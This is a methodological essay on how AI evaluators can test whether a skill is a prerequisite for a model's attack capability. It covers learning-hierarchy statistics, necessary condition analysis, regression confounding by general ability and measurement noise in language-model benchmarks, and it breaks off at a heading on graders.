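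Early measures for validating learning hierarchies were poor. Gagné's index, the proportion of positive transfer, counted pupils who passed both skills or failed both as support for the hierarchy, and pupils who passed only the higher one as evidence against it. Phillips and Kane, in *On Validating Learning Hierarchies*, gave 111 children in grades 3 to 6 two tests of whole-number addition. One test followed the logical order of the subtasks and the other put the same items in random order, but the index validated both orderings.

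For example, if 20 of 40 pupils pass both skills, 18 fail both and 2 pass only the lower one, the index is 38 ÷ 38, or 1. If the researcher reverses the hierarchy by mistake, the index is 38 ÷ 40, or 0.95, which still looks excellent. Pupils who pass both skills or fail both raise the index, but their results don't show which skill depends on the other.

White complained in a 1973 review that such techniques provided no statistical test that allowed for measurement error. Researchers had to tolerate some exceptions, because pupils make slips, but had no principled way to decide how many. The test of inclusion was a response to this problem.

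Three years later C. Mitchell Dayton and George Macready showed that it was a special case of a more general approach, the latent-class model. The researcher lists the classes of test-taker that could exist if the theory is true. A computer then finds the class sizes and the error rates for each question that best fit the answers, and predicts how many people should give each pattern of answers. If the predictions of a model without a "higher skill only" class are far from the observed counts, that is evidence against the theory. This method uses all the answers instead of one suspicious combination, and it can handle long chains of skills as well as branching ones.

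It also requires more data. Two questions on each of two skills can produce 16 patterns of answers, so 40 AI models would average only 2.5 per pattern, too few to trust the usual test of fit. Most of these statistical models also treat a skill as something one either has or lacks. Some later versions added a class of learners who are still acquiring the skill and answer inconsistently, and many language models probably fit that description.

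White also warned that people may forget a skill after using it to learn a harder one. He cited only one experiment, which changed the questions between its two tests and so may not have measured forgetting. Still, a skill can be necessary for *learning* an attack without being necessary for *carrying it out*. If a model loses the skill in later training and can still attack, evaluators can't clear models just because they lack the skill, though the skill may still give early warning.

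### Necessary condition analysis

The test of inclusion treats abilities as present or absent, but evaluators usually have percentages. Jan Dul, a management researcher, developed necessary condition analysis for graded scores. An analyst plots each case with the condition on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. If high outcomes require a substantial amount of the condition, the upper-left corner of the plot will be empty. The analyst then draws a ceiling line along the top of the points. The effect size is the empty area above this line divided by the total area where points could have fallen.

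This is a better question than how strongly the condition and the outcome are correlated. Dul, van der Laan and colleagues write that the method predicts the outcome will be absent when the condition is absent, but does not predict that it will be present when the condition is present. Their example is research in which intelligence appeared to be necessary for creativity. The method does not explain the points under the ceiling, so it can identify a prerequisite even when that prerequisite explains little variance.

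The weakness of necessary condition analysis (NCA) is that a corner of the scatterplot can be empty even when neither ability is necessary for the other. Any two abilities that rise together leave few cases with a low score on one and a high score on the other, and a small sample may have none. Feraco (2026), in *The Bare Necessities of NCA*, simulated abilities that were merely correlated (at about 0.40). The average effect size fell from 0.201 with 250 people to 0.172 with 10,000, because the larger samples filled in parts of the corner that the smaller ones had left empty by chance. With the twenty or forty models an AI evaluator might have, chance would leave even more of the corner empty.

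The developers have answered several earlier critics. ERIM's *Publications about misinterpretations and critique on NCA*, a page from the Rotterdam research institute where the method is based, accepts that unrelated variables can leave an empty corner, but points out that a significance test can detect this by shuffling the data to see how often chance would produce a gap of the same size. Critics also objected that the test gives significant results for variables related in some other way. ERIM replies that a significant result only rules out chance, and that a researcher should also have a theoretical reason to expect necessity and an effect size of, for example, at least 0.1.

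Feraco's simulated correlation of 0.40 exceeds that minimum even with 10,000 people, so theory has to provide most of the support for calling something a prerequisite. The evaluator's reasons for thinking that an attacker must move between machines therefore matter more than the plot.

None of these replies deals with measurement error. In Feraco's simulations, more reliable questionnaires raised the average correlation from 0.255 to 0.366 but lowered the effect size from 0.132 to 0.087. Increasing the answer options from four to seven doubled the effect size, from 0.080 to 0.165, but hardly changed the correlation. Feraco concludes that the estimates will not be credible until the method can account for measurement error.

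His simulations contain no real prerequisite, so they show how the method can find one that isn't there. When the prerequisite is real, noise can hide it, because a model with a high attack score may get a low skill score by chance and land in the corner that should be empty. *Chapter 4 Data analysis* of the method's handbook defines an outlier as a case whose removal changes the effect size a great deal, and one false counterexample can fit that definition. The evaluator should retest that model rather than just delete it, since a real counterexample would look the same.

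Political scientists have met this problem with qualitative comparative analysis, which uses yes-or-no codings to find which combinations of conditions go with an outcome. The article *Qualitative comparative analysis* argues that the method is justified for testing strict rules if the measures are free of error, which they almost never are, and that ignoring the errors can lead to dramatically misleading conclusions. Of the methods described here, only the test of inclusion and its latent-class relatives include measurement error in their calculations.

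### The order in which language models learn

If one skill requires another, no model should acquire the dependent skill first. Researchers can check this by testing saved copies of a model from different points in its training. This way, they compare the model with earlier versions of itself instead of with other models.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When*, did so with open models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested about twenty copies of each model and recorded when its accuracy first passed a fixed threshold.

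In 54 of the 76 composite cases reported, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its components. It emerged before one component in 19 cases and before both in three. If the components were strict prerequisites and the tests were perfect, no composite task would have emerged before any of its components.

Noise may explain some of the inversions. The tests of changing a letter to upper or lower case had only 26 items each, so a model with a true accuracy of 80 per cent would typically score about 8 points too high or too low, which is enough to move the point at which it crosses a threshold. But the three strongest inversions all involve the first-letter task, which had 190 items and a typical error of only about 3 points.

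Liu and colleagues' examples suggest a systematic cause. In the simple task, the model is given "the cat went up the tree" and must answer "t". In the composite tasks, it is given a single word. Picking the first letter of a sentence may be harder than picking the first letter of a word. If so, the component test measured more than the composite task required. A model can also take a shortcut. One composite task is to translate "hello" into Spanish and give the first letter. Since "hola" also begins with "h", a model could answer correctly without translating. AI evaluators can make both mistakes when testing whether a model can carry out an attack, by writing a skill test that is harder than anything in the attack or by building a simulated network that has an unintended way in.

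Liu and colleagues say that the dependencies are built into their tasks and may not exist inside the models. Their results also depend on what counts as having a skill. With fixed accuracy thresholds, different models learned the tasks in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 at the 80 per cent threshold. When a skill instead counted as learned once a model reached a given fraction of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5.

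Even if the supposed prerequisite had always been learned first, that would not have shown it was necessary. Models learn easy things before hard ones, so an easy task will usually come before a hard one even when the two are unrelated, much as a random ordering met the standard set by Gagné's index. The order of learning can therefore only rule out a prerequisite, and only if the tests are good enough.

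### Skills that fail to combine

A model may have every component skill of a task and still fail at the whole task. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), researchers taught small open models separate skills, such as shifting a string of digits to the left or swapping neighbouring digits. For each skill they trained a soft prompt, a short block of learned numbers placed before the input, and left the model itself unchanged.

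When a model had to apply two skills in a single call, its average accuracy was at most 7.6 per cent. When it applied one skill, wrote down the result and applied the other in a second call, the average was between 88.2 and 100 per cent. The component skills were necessary for the two-call procedure but far from sufficient in a single call. A researcher who correlated component skills with single-call success would have found almost no correlation, because hardly any model succeeded.

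The gap between one call and two also depends on elicitation. A tester who allowed only one call would conclude that the models couldn't do the combined task, when they needed only a second step and somewhere to write down the first result. So the share of models with the skill that also have the target capability, which is q in the formula for explained variance, depends partly on the test conditions.

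Another experiment casts doubt on what it means to have a skill, because two versions of a skill that look the same in a test can work quite differently as parts of a larger task. On two of the models, the researchers trained a new skill alongside existing ones until the pairs worked together, with median accuracies of 98.0 and 95.3 per cent. When they replaced the existing skills with others that performed the same operations and scored at least 90 per cent alone, the medians dropped to 12.7 and 0.5 per cent.

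The experiments test artificial skills in models with at most 7 billion parameters and don't involve agents that plan and correct themselves. A leading model that works through an attack over many steps is closer to the two-call condition, where combining skills was easy, so the failures in a single call shouldn't reassure an evaluator.

### Teaching or removing the skill

Correlations, counts of exceptions and training orders all rely on existing differences between models. If every current model has the skill, none of these methods can show whether the attack requires it. An evaluator can find out with an experiment, in which she removes the skill from a model that can carry out the attack and then tries the attack again.

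Noise is much easier to deal with in such an experiment. Suppose the model completes the attack in 60 per cent of attempts. If removing the skill made no difference, the altered model would fail ten times in a row only about once in ten thousand sets of ten attempts. She can therefore learn more about that model from ten attempts than from a correlation across 190 models, because she is comparing the model with itself and can repeat the attack as often as her budget allows.

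The possible results don't all count equally.

| Experiment | If the model can then carry out the attack | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the skill from a model that can attack | This model doesn't need the skill | It probably needs the skill, unless the removal damaged something else |
| Teach the skill to a model that can't attack | The skill was probably what it lacked | Little follows, because it may lack other things as well |
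| Teach the attack to a model without the skill, and test the skill again afterwards | If it still lacks the skill, the skill isn't necessary | The skill may be necessary, or the teaching may have been poor |

Teaching the skill is the most natural experiment, but it is the least informative about whether the skill is necessary. White and Gagné proposed a version for schools, in which half the pupils learn the lower skill before everyone tries to learn the higher one. Liu and colleagues report that Mayee Chen and colleagues used a similar idea for language models in 2023, counting one skill as dependent on another if training on the second reduces the data needed to learn the first. Both methods can show that a skill helps, but a skill can make learning much faster without being necessary, and a developer with enough data could train the higher skill without it.

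Evaluators can remove a skill by training the model to lose it or by disabling the parts of the network that seem to produce it, but either method may damage other abilities. A sensible control is to remove an unrelated skill in the same way and check that the attack still works. *When Skills Fail to Compose* reports an experiment in which researchers disabled internal signals they had selected as possibly responsible for the combined behaviour. The behaviour didn't change in any of 32 cases. The researchers don't conclude that the signals are irrelevant, because the computation may be spread across the network or the intervention may not have done what they intended.

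Training can also make the test of a skill unreliable. In the same experiments, the researchers repaired failing pairs by adjusting one of the two skills with eight examples of the combined task. Median accuracy on the combined task rose from zero to between 4 and 52 per cent, depending on the model and the run, while median accuracy on the adjusted skill alone fell to between 1 and 23 per cent. The skill may have changed into a form that worked only in combination. This is at least as likely as the models having learned to do the combined task without that skill, which a tester who saw only the results might conclude.

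An evaluator who removes a skill therefore still has to show that it is gone. If she removes only half of it, and the model happens to do badly on ten short tasks, it will fail the skill test and then carry out the attack. That result would be a false counterexample to the claim that the attack requires the skill. She should test the altered model on many more tasks than the original twenty, and try hard to bring the skill back with better prompts and tools, before she accepts that the attack can succeed without it.

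## Why can general ability seem to replace the real prerequisite?

An evaluator who can't remove a skill from a model may have to rely on statistics to judge whether an attack depends on that skill. Strong models are good at almost everything, so models with the skill may do better in the attack only because they are more capable overall. The usual check is to add a general-ability score, such as a model's average over a dozen benchmarks, to the analysis and see whether the skill still helps to predict attack scores. If the skill test is noisy, this check is biased towards general ability, even when the attack depends only on the skill.

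### How the general score takes the credit

Multiple regression predicts an outcome from several scores at once and gives each score a coefficient. If the scores are standardised, so that each is measured in its own standard deviations, a predictor's coefficient is the predicted change in the attack score when that predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other stays the same.

Suppose the attack depends on the skill, with a true correlation of 0.7, and general ability has no separate effect. General ability correlates with the skill at 0.8, so it also correlates with the attack, at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. With perfect tests, the regression coefficient would be 0.7 for the skill and zero for general ability.

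Now let the skill test have a reliability of 0.4, while the general score contains no error. Noise multiplies both of the skill test's correlations by the square root of 0.4. Its correlation with the attack falls from 0.7 to 0.443, and its correlation with general ability from 0.8 to 0.506. The standard formulas for two predictors then give:

skill's coefficient = (0.443 − 0.56 × 0.506) ÷ (1 − 0.506²) ≈ 0.21

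general ability's coefficient = (0.56 − 0.443 × 0.506) ÷ (1 − 0.506²) ≈ 0.45

General ability now looks about twice as important as the skill, although it contributes nothing. This happens because the regression in effect compares models with the same general ability, and those models have similar skill. Of every 100 units of variance in the skill scores, 40 come from true skill and 60 from luck. General ability predicts 64 per cent of the variance in true skill, so among models that match on it, only 14.4 of the 40 units remain, along with all 60 units of luck. The reliability of the skill scores among these models is therefore 0.19 instead of 0.4. The general score contains information about true skill that the noisy skill scores don't capture, so it improves the prediction and gets a large coefficient.

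| Reliability of the skill test | Skill's coefficient | General ability's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

In this example, general ability has a larger coefficient than the skill once the skill test's reliability falls below 0.64. This reversal depends on the general ability score being much more precise than the skill score. If both had a reliability of 0.4, the skill would still have the larger coefficient, 0.37 compared with 0.24. But an average over a dozen benchmarks will usually be more precise than one short skill test. Noise in the attack scores matters less, because it shrinks both coefficients in the same proportion.

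With 40 models, the evaluator would find a significant coefficient for general ability about 80 per cent of the time and for the skill about 27 per cent of the time. In more than half of these studies, general ability would be significant and the skill would not. She would probably take the skill off her list, and her evidence would seem better than a simple correlation. With perfect tests, she would detect the skill's contribution 92 per cent of the time.

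### Ice cream and swimming pools

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, doubt many published claims that one trait predicts an outcome over and above another, because psychologists often make this mistake. They illustrate the mistake with simulated data for a summer of 120 days. Ice-cream sales and deaths in swimming pools both rise on hot days, so the two correlate at 0.49. After controlling for the recorded temperature, the correlation is −0.02, as it should be.

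Westfall and Yarkoni then replaced the thermometer with people's ratings of how hot the day felt. The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, which is fairly typical for a single survey question. After controlling for them, ice-cream sales still correlated with deaths at 0.33. The simulation produced a spurious link in 92 per cent of 10,000 repetitions. In the evaluator's problem, the skill corresponds to the temperature, her short test to the heat ratings and general ability to ice-cream sales.

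They also calculated how often researchers would go wrong in more ordinary studies. In each row below, the predictor has no effect of its own, so a test at the 5 per cent level should find an effect 5 per cent of the time. The second column gives both the predictor's true correlation with the real cause and the real cause's true correlation with the outcome.

| Sample size | True correlations | False findings, reliability 0.4 | False findings, reliability 0.8 |
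|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The rate for 120 cases is far below the 92 per cent in the ice-cream example because the underlying correlations in the table are weaker and the irrelevant predictor is as noisy as the real cause, which partly hides the spurious link.

Larger samples make the error more frequent. Controlling for a noisy score leaves a correlation between the irrelevant predictor and the outcome. Because this correlation is a real feature of the measured scores, it doesn't shrink as the sample grows, and a larger study is more likely to detect it. In the evaluator's example, general ability would be falsely significant about 46 per cent of the time with 20 models, 80 per cent with 40 and over 99 per cent with 100.

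Westfall and Yarkoni found that the error rate usually peaks when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7, because very noisy tests can't detect any effect, real or spurious. The evaluator can't count on noise to limit her errors in this way, because their result assumes that both predictors get noisier together, whereas her general score stays precise. As her skill test gets noisier, general ability's coefficient keeps rising towards 0.56.

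Noise can also make one ability look like two. Suppose two tests measure the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.8, and that ability correlates at 0.5 with the outcome. Both tests will be significant predictors in more than 65 per cent of studies with 300 cases. Each test adds information only because it helps average out the other's random error. So the evaluator can't conclude that the skill and general ability are different abilities just because both are significant.

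### Benchmarks that rise together

The correlation of 0.8 between the skill and general ability is realistic for language models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, ranging from common sense to medical questions. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.675. A single weighted sum of the scores, the first principal component, captured 71 per cent of the variance. Psychologists call a common element like this in test scores a general factor.

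More recent models are at least as uniform. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a public leaderboard from July 2026, using the 96 configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component captured 79 per cent of the variance. Noise weakens the measured correlations, so the true ones are probably higher. If the skill and general ability in the example correlated at 0.9 instead of 0.8, the coefficient would be 0.12 for a skill test with a reliability of 0.4, and 0.56 for general ability.

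Some of this uniformity comes from comparing old models with new ones, since later models tend to be better at everything. In Krakauer (2026), *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the first component of five benchmarks captured 90 per cent of the variance across 19 models, and 77 per cent after the release-date trend was removed. A similar adjustment by Zhu lowered the general factor's share by about 15 percentage points. Zhu notes that release date reflects real improvement, not noise. Removing the trend makes the skills easier to tell apart, but it also discards real differences in skill, so luck makes up more of what remains.

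Krakauer also looked for narrower abilities under the general one. After subtracting the first component, he found that most pairs of benchmarks were negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24, and he interprets this as specialisation that the general factor had masked. But the subtraction itself would produce roughly that average for any set of models. All five benchmarks had nearly equal weight in the component, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's average score, which leaves five remainders that sum to about zero and therefore have an average correlation of about −0.25. His stronger evidence comes from removing only the release-date trend, which does not force the average correlation to be negative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science were then closely related (0.86), as were school arithmetic and coding (0.90), while arithmetic and science were less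 so (0.47). These figures are only suggestive because they come from just 19 models.

### Is the general factor just model size?

The largest of these studies is Kearns (2025), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Kearns compared the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. The average correlation between scores on different sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he subtracted the score that each model's size predicted.

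In a conventional factor model of the same scores, one dominant factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the puzzle sets share. Kearns considers this factor a proxy for model size. He proposes a structured capabilities model, in which size influences several separate capabilities, and these capabilities, plus an error for each test, determine the scores. Its three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance. They roughly correspond to simple counting and parsing, reasoning that needs some feel for meaning, and keeping track of many steps.

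The evidence that size explains the dominant factor is weaker than Kearns suggests. Size predicts just under half of that factor's variance. The structured model differs from the conventional one in accounting for size, but Kearns also rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the S-shaped curve along which they rise with size. When he rescaled the scores but left size out, the three largest factors had 41, 37 and 14 per cent, almost the same as before. So the rescaling seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and accounting for size seems to have added little.

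Kearns also tested whether the capabilities he identified predict scores on puzzles left out of the analysis. They predicted scores better than principal components, which don't account for measurement error, on 12 of the 19 sets, but the average improvement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). He makes no causal claims, and all the tests were multiple-choice puzzles, so an evaluator can't assume that skills used in cyberattacks divide the same way.

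Zhu's leaderboard gives better evidence that separate abilities exist under the general factor. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. The whole set had only one factor by the usual statistical criteria, so these four did not form a separate group. Zhu then predicted each of the four from the other eleven benchmarks, using either one general factor or three factors. With linear methods, which fitted best, using three factors reduced the squared prediction error by about 4 per cent of the variance in scores, and the interval around that gain excluded zero. With tree-based methods, one factor did better. The linear methods also predicted the other eight benchmarks better with three factors. A data set can therefore appear to have a single factor while containing traces of narrower abilities that a noisy regression could easily miss.

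### When the sceptic is right

Sometimes a test named for a specific skill measures little more than general ability. Ren and colleagues checked benchmarks that AI developers use to measure safety. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, had a correlation of 0.81 with chat models' general capability scores. For a test of moral knowledge, the correlation was 0.82. Independent random errors can only weaken a correlation, so they can't explain such high figures. An evaluator who finds a correlation this strong should doubt whether the test measures a separate skill.

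A low correlation is harder to interpret, because it could mean that a benchmark measures something distinct from general capability, as Ren and colleagues infer, or that it is a noisy test of general capability. In *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) studied 51 models on twelve tests of spatial and robotic reasoning. Eleven of the tests together predicted only 32 per cent of the variance in the twelfth, RealWorldQA. They attribute this to the distinct information RealWorldQA adds, but concede that noise could have the same effect.

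Luck with individual questions can't be the main reason here. RealWorldQA has 765 questions and the average score is 68 per cent, so such luck moves a score by about 1.7 points, while the spread between models is 9 points. But Navasardyan and Davtyan took many scores from developers' own reports, and differences in how developers ran the test could have added more noise.

The sceptic's claim that general ability drives success in the attack can also mean two things. One is that more training makes a model better at moving between machines, which makes the attack possible. General ability would then be the deeper cause, but the skill would still be a prerequisite. The other is that a generally able model finds another way to succeed without the skill. Only the second meaning gives the evaluator a reason to stop treating the skill as a prerequisite, and a regression can't establish it, because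 regressions only describe differences in performance.

General ability may not be a cause. Krakauer distinguishes a general factor that only summarises correlated scores from one that refers to a real mechanism inside the models. He points out that shared training data, or later models simply being better, could produce the summary factor without any such mechanism. If the general score is only a summary of many skills, a large coefficient for it doesn't identify anything a model could use in place of the missing skill.

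### Data that would separate the two explanations

The three correlations in the example fit two explanations equally well. The attack could depend only on the skill, if the skill test has a reliability of 0.4, or it could depend mostly on general ability and slightly on the skill, if the test is perfectly reliable. The evaluator can't tell which is right without knowing how reliable the test is.

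The most direct way to find out is to improve the skill test and run the regression again. By the Spearman–Brown formula, six times as many tasks would raise the test's reliability from 0.4 to 0.8. If the attack depends only on the skill, the skill's coefficient should rise from 0.21 to 0.46, and the coefficient for general ability should fall from 0.45 to 0.23. If only general ability matters, the skill's coefficient should stay near zero and the coefficient for general ability should stay near 0.56. The general score should not include the skill test, because luck on the skill tasks would affect both predictors.

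Statistical methods that account for known unreliability can also separate the explanations, but they need many models. Suppose general ability does add something beyond the skill, with a partial correlation of 0.3, and the two overlap heavily. In Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations, detecting a contribution of that size takes about 80 cases if the control variable, here the skill, is measured perfectly, about 180 if its measure has a reliability of 0.8, and about 1,200 if the reliability is 0.4. Zhu had 96 configurations, some of them the same model at different settings.

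The evaluator can also look for models that have similar general ability but differ in the skill. Some of the robotics models in Navasardyan and Davtyan's study were made by further training a known open model, so researchers can compare each with its original. If the evaluator trains an open model in the skill this way, she should check that its general score hardly changes. If it doesn't, a large improvement in the attack can't be due to general ability.

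A longer test may not fix the errors caused by poor elicitation. Elicitation that lowers every model's score equally still doesn't distort the regression, but a prompt that works well for some models and badly for others, for reasons unrelated to their skill, distorts it much as luck does. Unless the evaluator also varies the prompts and tools, the skill's coefficient will stay low however many tasks she adds, and she will wrongly conclude that general ability is the real prerequisite.

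## How noisy are the tests given to language models?

The noisier the evaluator's skill test is, the more her regression attributes to general ability rather than to the skill. She needs to know how consistently a test ranks models. Researchers have measured the noise in many language-model tests, but most published reliability coefficients show how consistently a test ranks its *questions* by difficulty.

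Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, divides the error in an average score according to where it comes from. Leaving out the interactions between sources, his formula is roughly:

error variance = Q ÷ N + P ÷ V + G ÷ M + E ÷ (N × V × M × R)

Q, P and G are the variances due to questions, prompts and graders, and E is the randomness of single attempts. N, V, M and R are the numbers of questions, prompts, graders and runs. If an evaluator uses only one prompt, adding questions does not shrink the P term. In Messing's studies of safety and ideology ratings, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than those that included every term.

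| Source of variation | Do more questions reduce it? | Do more runs reduce it? | What else does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Yes | No | Giving all models the same questions |
| Randomness between runs | Yes | Yes | Nothing dependable |
| Prompt wording and answer order | Only effects that vary by question | No | Averaging over several prompts |
| Wrong answer keys | No | No | Correcting the key |
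| Choice of grader | Only disagreements about particular answers | No | Using several graders |
| Tools around the model | Only effects that vary by question | No | Trying several sets of tools |

### Which questions the test contains

HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 questions. Wang (2025) calculates in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that if a model passes half of them, its score has a standard error of 4 points. If the errors of two such models were independent, their scores would have to be 11 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant.

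But questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, so some of that luck cancels when two models answer the same questions. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of the difference between two similar models is usually about the same as that of one score. If the errors in the two scores were independent, it would be 1.4 times as large. If the evaluator's ten tasks vary in difficulty as benchmark questions do, her test's reliability among the twenty models would be about 0.3 instead of 0.2.

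A hard question does little harm to a comparison between models unless it is harder for some than for others of equal ability. Messing analysed MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. About 80 per cent of the uncertainty in average accuracy came from differences in difficulty between questions. Another 10.5 per cent came from questions that suited some models better than others, and of the two, only this source can change which model scores higher.

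Adding questions to a test helps less if they all come from one source. *Beyond Gain* (2026) describes tests of whether AI agents still need the packaged instructions, called skills, that developers give them for particular jobs. When the researchers reran the same task, the average of three runs had a reliability of 0.90. When they wrote new tasks for 40 skills, scores on two pairs of tasks correlated at 0.549 if the pairs came from the same batch, but only 0.285 if they came from different batches. These correlations compare skills, not models, and they are low partly because the researchers chose 40 skills in the middle of the range. Still, rerunning only the original tasks would have led them to greatly overestimate how well they measured the skill. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take ten pairs of tasks, each from a different batch, according to the Spearman–Brown formula.

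In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the scores of 37 models on HELM, which combines 16 sets of tasks. The ranking hardly changed when they used only a tenth of the questions in each set, but choosing different sets could easily have changed it, including which model came first.

### Running the same test again

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They tested three models with two sets of tools and two randomness settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. Within each combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard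 deviation was mostly between 1 and 2 points.

Results on individual tasks were much less stable. The model DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4 per cent of tasks per attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9 per cent of the tasks at least once but only 15.5 per cent every time. The total is steadier because good luck on one task offsets bad luck on another, but luck evens out less on a short test. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 5 points on 50 similar tasks and 11 points on ten. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on Arabic-language models, also found that small tests varied most. Across three runs of each test, almost 90 per cent of results varied by less than a point, but one test with 100 questions had an average standard deviation of 3.1 points.

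Setting the temperature to zero makes a model always choose the most likely next word, but it doesn't remove the randomness in practice. Small differences in how the hardware carries out the calculations can change a word, and an agent's later steps then diverge. Bjarnason and colleagues found no less variation at zero. They also found that DeepSWE-preview's average score with one set of tools fell from 31.4 to 20.4 per cent, so the setting added a systematic loss to the random error it was meant to reduce.

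For a fixed number of attempts, adding new questions improves a test more than repeating old ones, because each new question reduces both the error from the choice of questions and the error from random variation between runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 400 attempts, where differences between questions have five times the variance of differences between runs. Trying 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68 per cent lower than trying ten questions 40 times.

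An evaluator with no new questions left can still reduce noise a great deal by repeating runs. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, randomness between runs is usually the larger part of the remaining noise. On HumanEval, comparing models on the same questions reduces the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to 8, and also averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

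*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of the variance in results to repeated runs, but that figure covers only shifts that affect a whole run. If a model passes question 12 and fails question 30 in one run, then does the reverse in the next, the change counts towards the unexplained remainder, which was about a quarter of the variance. Much of that remainder is probably also randomness between runs.

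### Prompt wording and answer order

Li and Ni asked small open models the same multiple-choice questions in 16 versions, combining four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the answer options. For every model, a single version measured the difficulty of the questions with a reliability of at most 0.65. This figure concerns differences between questions, not between models. Which questions a model gets wrong therefore depends a good deal on the prompt, but its total score can stay much the same if the gains and losses cancel.

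On ARC-Easy, adding two worked examples to the prompt turned Llama-3.2-3B's 3.8-point lead over Qwen2-1.5B into a 16.6-point deficit. The examples lowered Llama's score by 10 to 51 points, depending on the wording of the instructions. Across four benchmarks, Li and Ni found that adding examples clearly reversed the order in 16 of 270 pairs of models, 15 of which included Llama. In 221 pairs, the same model clearly won both with and without examples. Adding examples therefore left most rankings unchanged but badly distorted one model's results.

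Estimates of how much prompts affect scores vary widely. In Messing's study, average accuracy on MMLU ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent across four prompts, and prompts accounted for 2.7 per cent of the uncertainty. But he cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone moved accuracy by up to 76 points. Messing deliberately kept the answer format the same in all his prompts, which probably explains much of the difference. A model that misunderstands the format can fail almost every question, while a change of phrasing usually matters less.

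Rephrasing prompts can affect how models rank. *GYROval* (2026) summarises a study by Mizrahi and colleagues that ranked models under different paraphrased prompt templates and measured agreement between the rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was below 0.55 on 10 of 25 tasks. On 15 tasks, at least one pair of templates produced negatively correlated rankings.

Some studies also count randomness between runs as an effect of the prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026), cited by Messing, found that changes to the input that preserve its meaning explain nearly half the variance in performance. But it ran each version of a question only once, and a model might have changed its answer even if given the same prompt again, so the paper treats its estimate as an upper bound.

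### Wrong answer keys and several right answers

A model can also lose points because the test is faulty. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to several leading models and checked by hand every question that at least one model had failed. They corrected wrong answers in the answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. On most of the benchmarks, these faults accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

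The share was so high partly because the benchmarks were easy for those models, so they made few genuine mistakes. The number of faulty questions varied widely between tests. The researchers removed none of the 200 questions in two of the logic tests, 86 of 250 in one reading test, and 352 of 600 in a test about images. Excluding the image test, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions, or about one in ten. The true number of faulty questions could be higher, because they didn't inspect questions on which every model agreed with the answer key.

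A wrong answer key lowers every competent model's score by the same amount, much as the clumsy prompt lowered the scores of all twenty models. Rerunning the test won't help, and neither will adding questions from the same source, which will contain about the same proportion of faults. A wrong key hardly affects a correlation between models, but it can make a pass mark impossible to reach. Blaming the key for all remaining errors is risky, because no model got everything right on most of the cleaned benchmarks. The faulty questions had been hiding a real weakness. When asked to name the second of two events, several models named the first more than 85 per cent of the time.

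Some questions have several legitimate answers, and an answer key that accepts only one of them limits what any model can score. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task's "reliability ceiling" as the share of the uncertainty about the expected answer that the question can resolve. This is different from the reliability of a test. Suppose four answers are equally likely beforehand, and the question rules out two, but the choice between the other two depends on a fact it doesn't mention. The uncertainty falls from two bits to one, so the ceiling is 0.5, and even a perfect model would match the key only half the time.

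Supplying the missing fact raises the ceiling. Majumdar argues that no extra information can remove the gap if the choice depends on taste. His result doesn't apply if the grader accepts every legitimate answer, as when any program that passes a set of checks counts as correct. Many cyber tasks are graded this way, but advice on a laboratory problem may not be. As evidence, Majumdar points out that the best scores on most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum, whereas the mathematics benchmarks that have levelled off did so near 100 per cent. The pattern fits his theory, but models trained in similar ways could also level off at the same score for other reasons.

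### Graders

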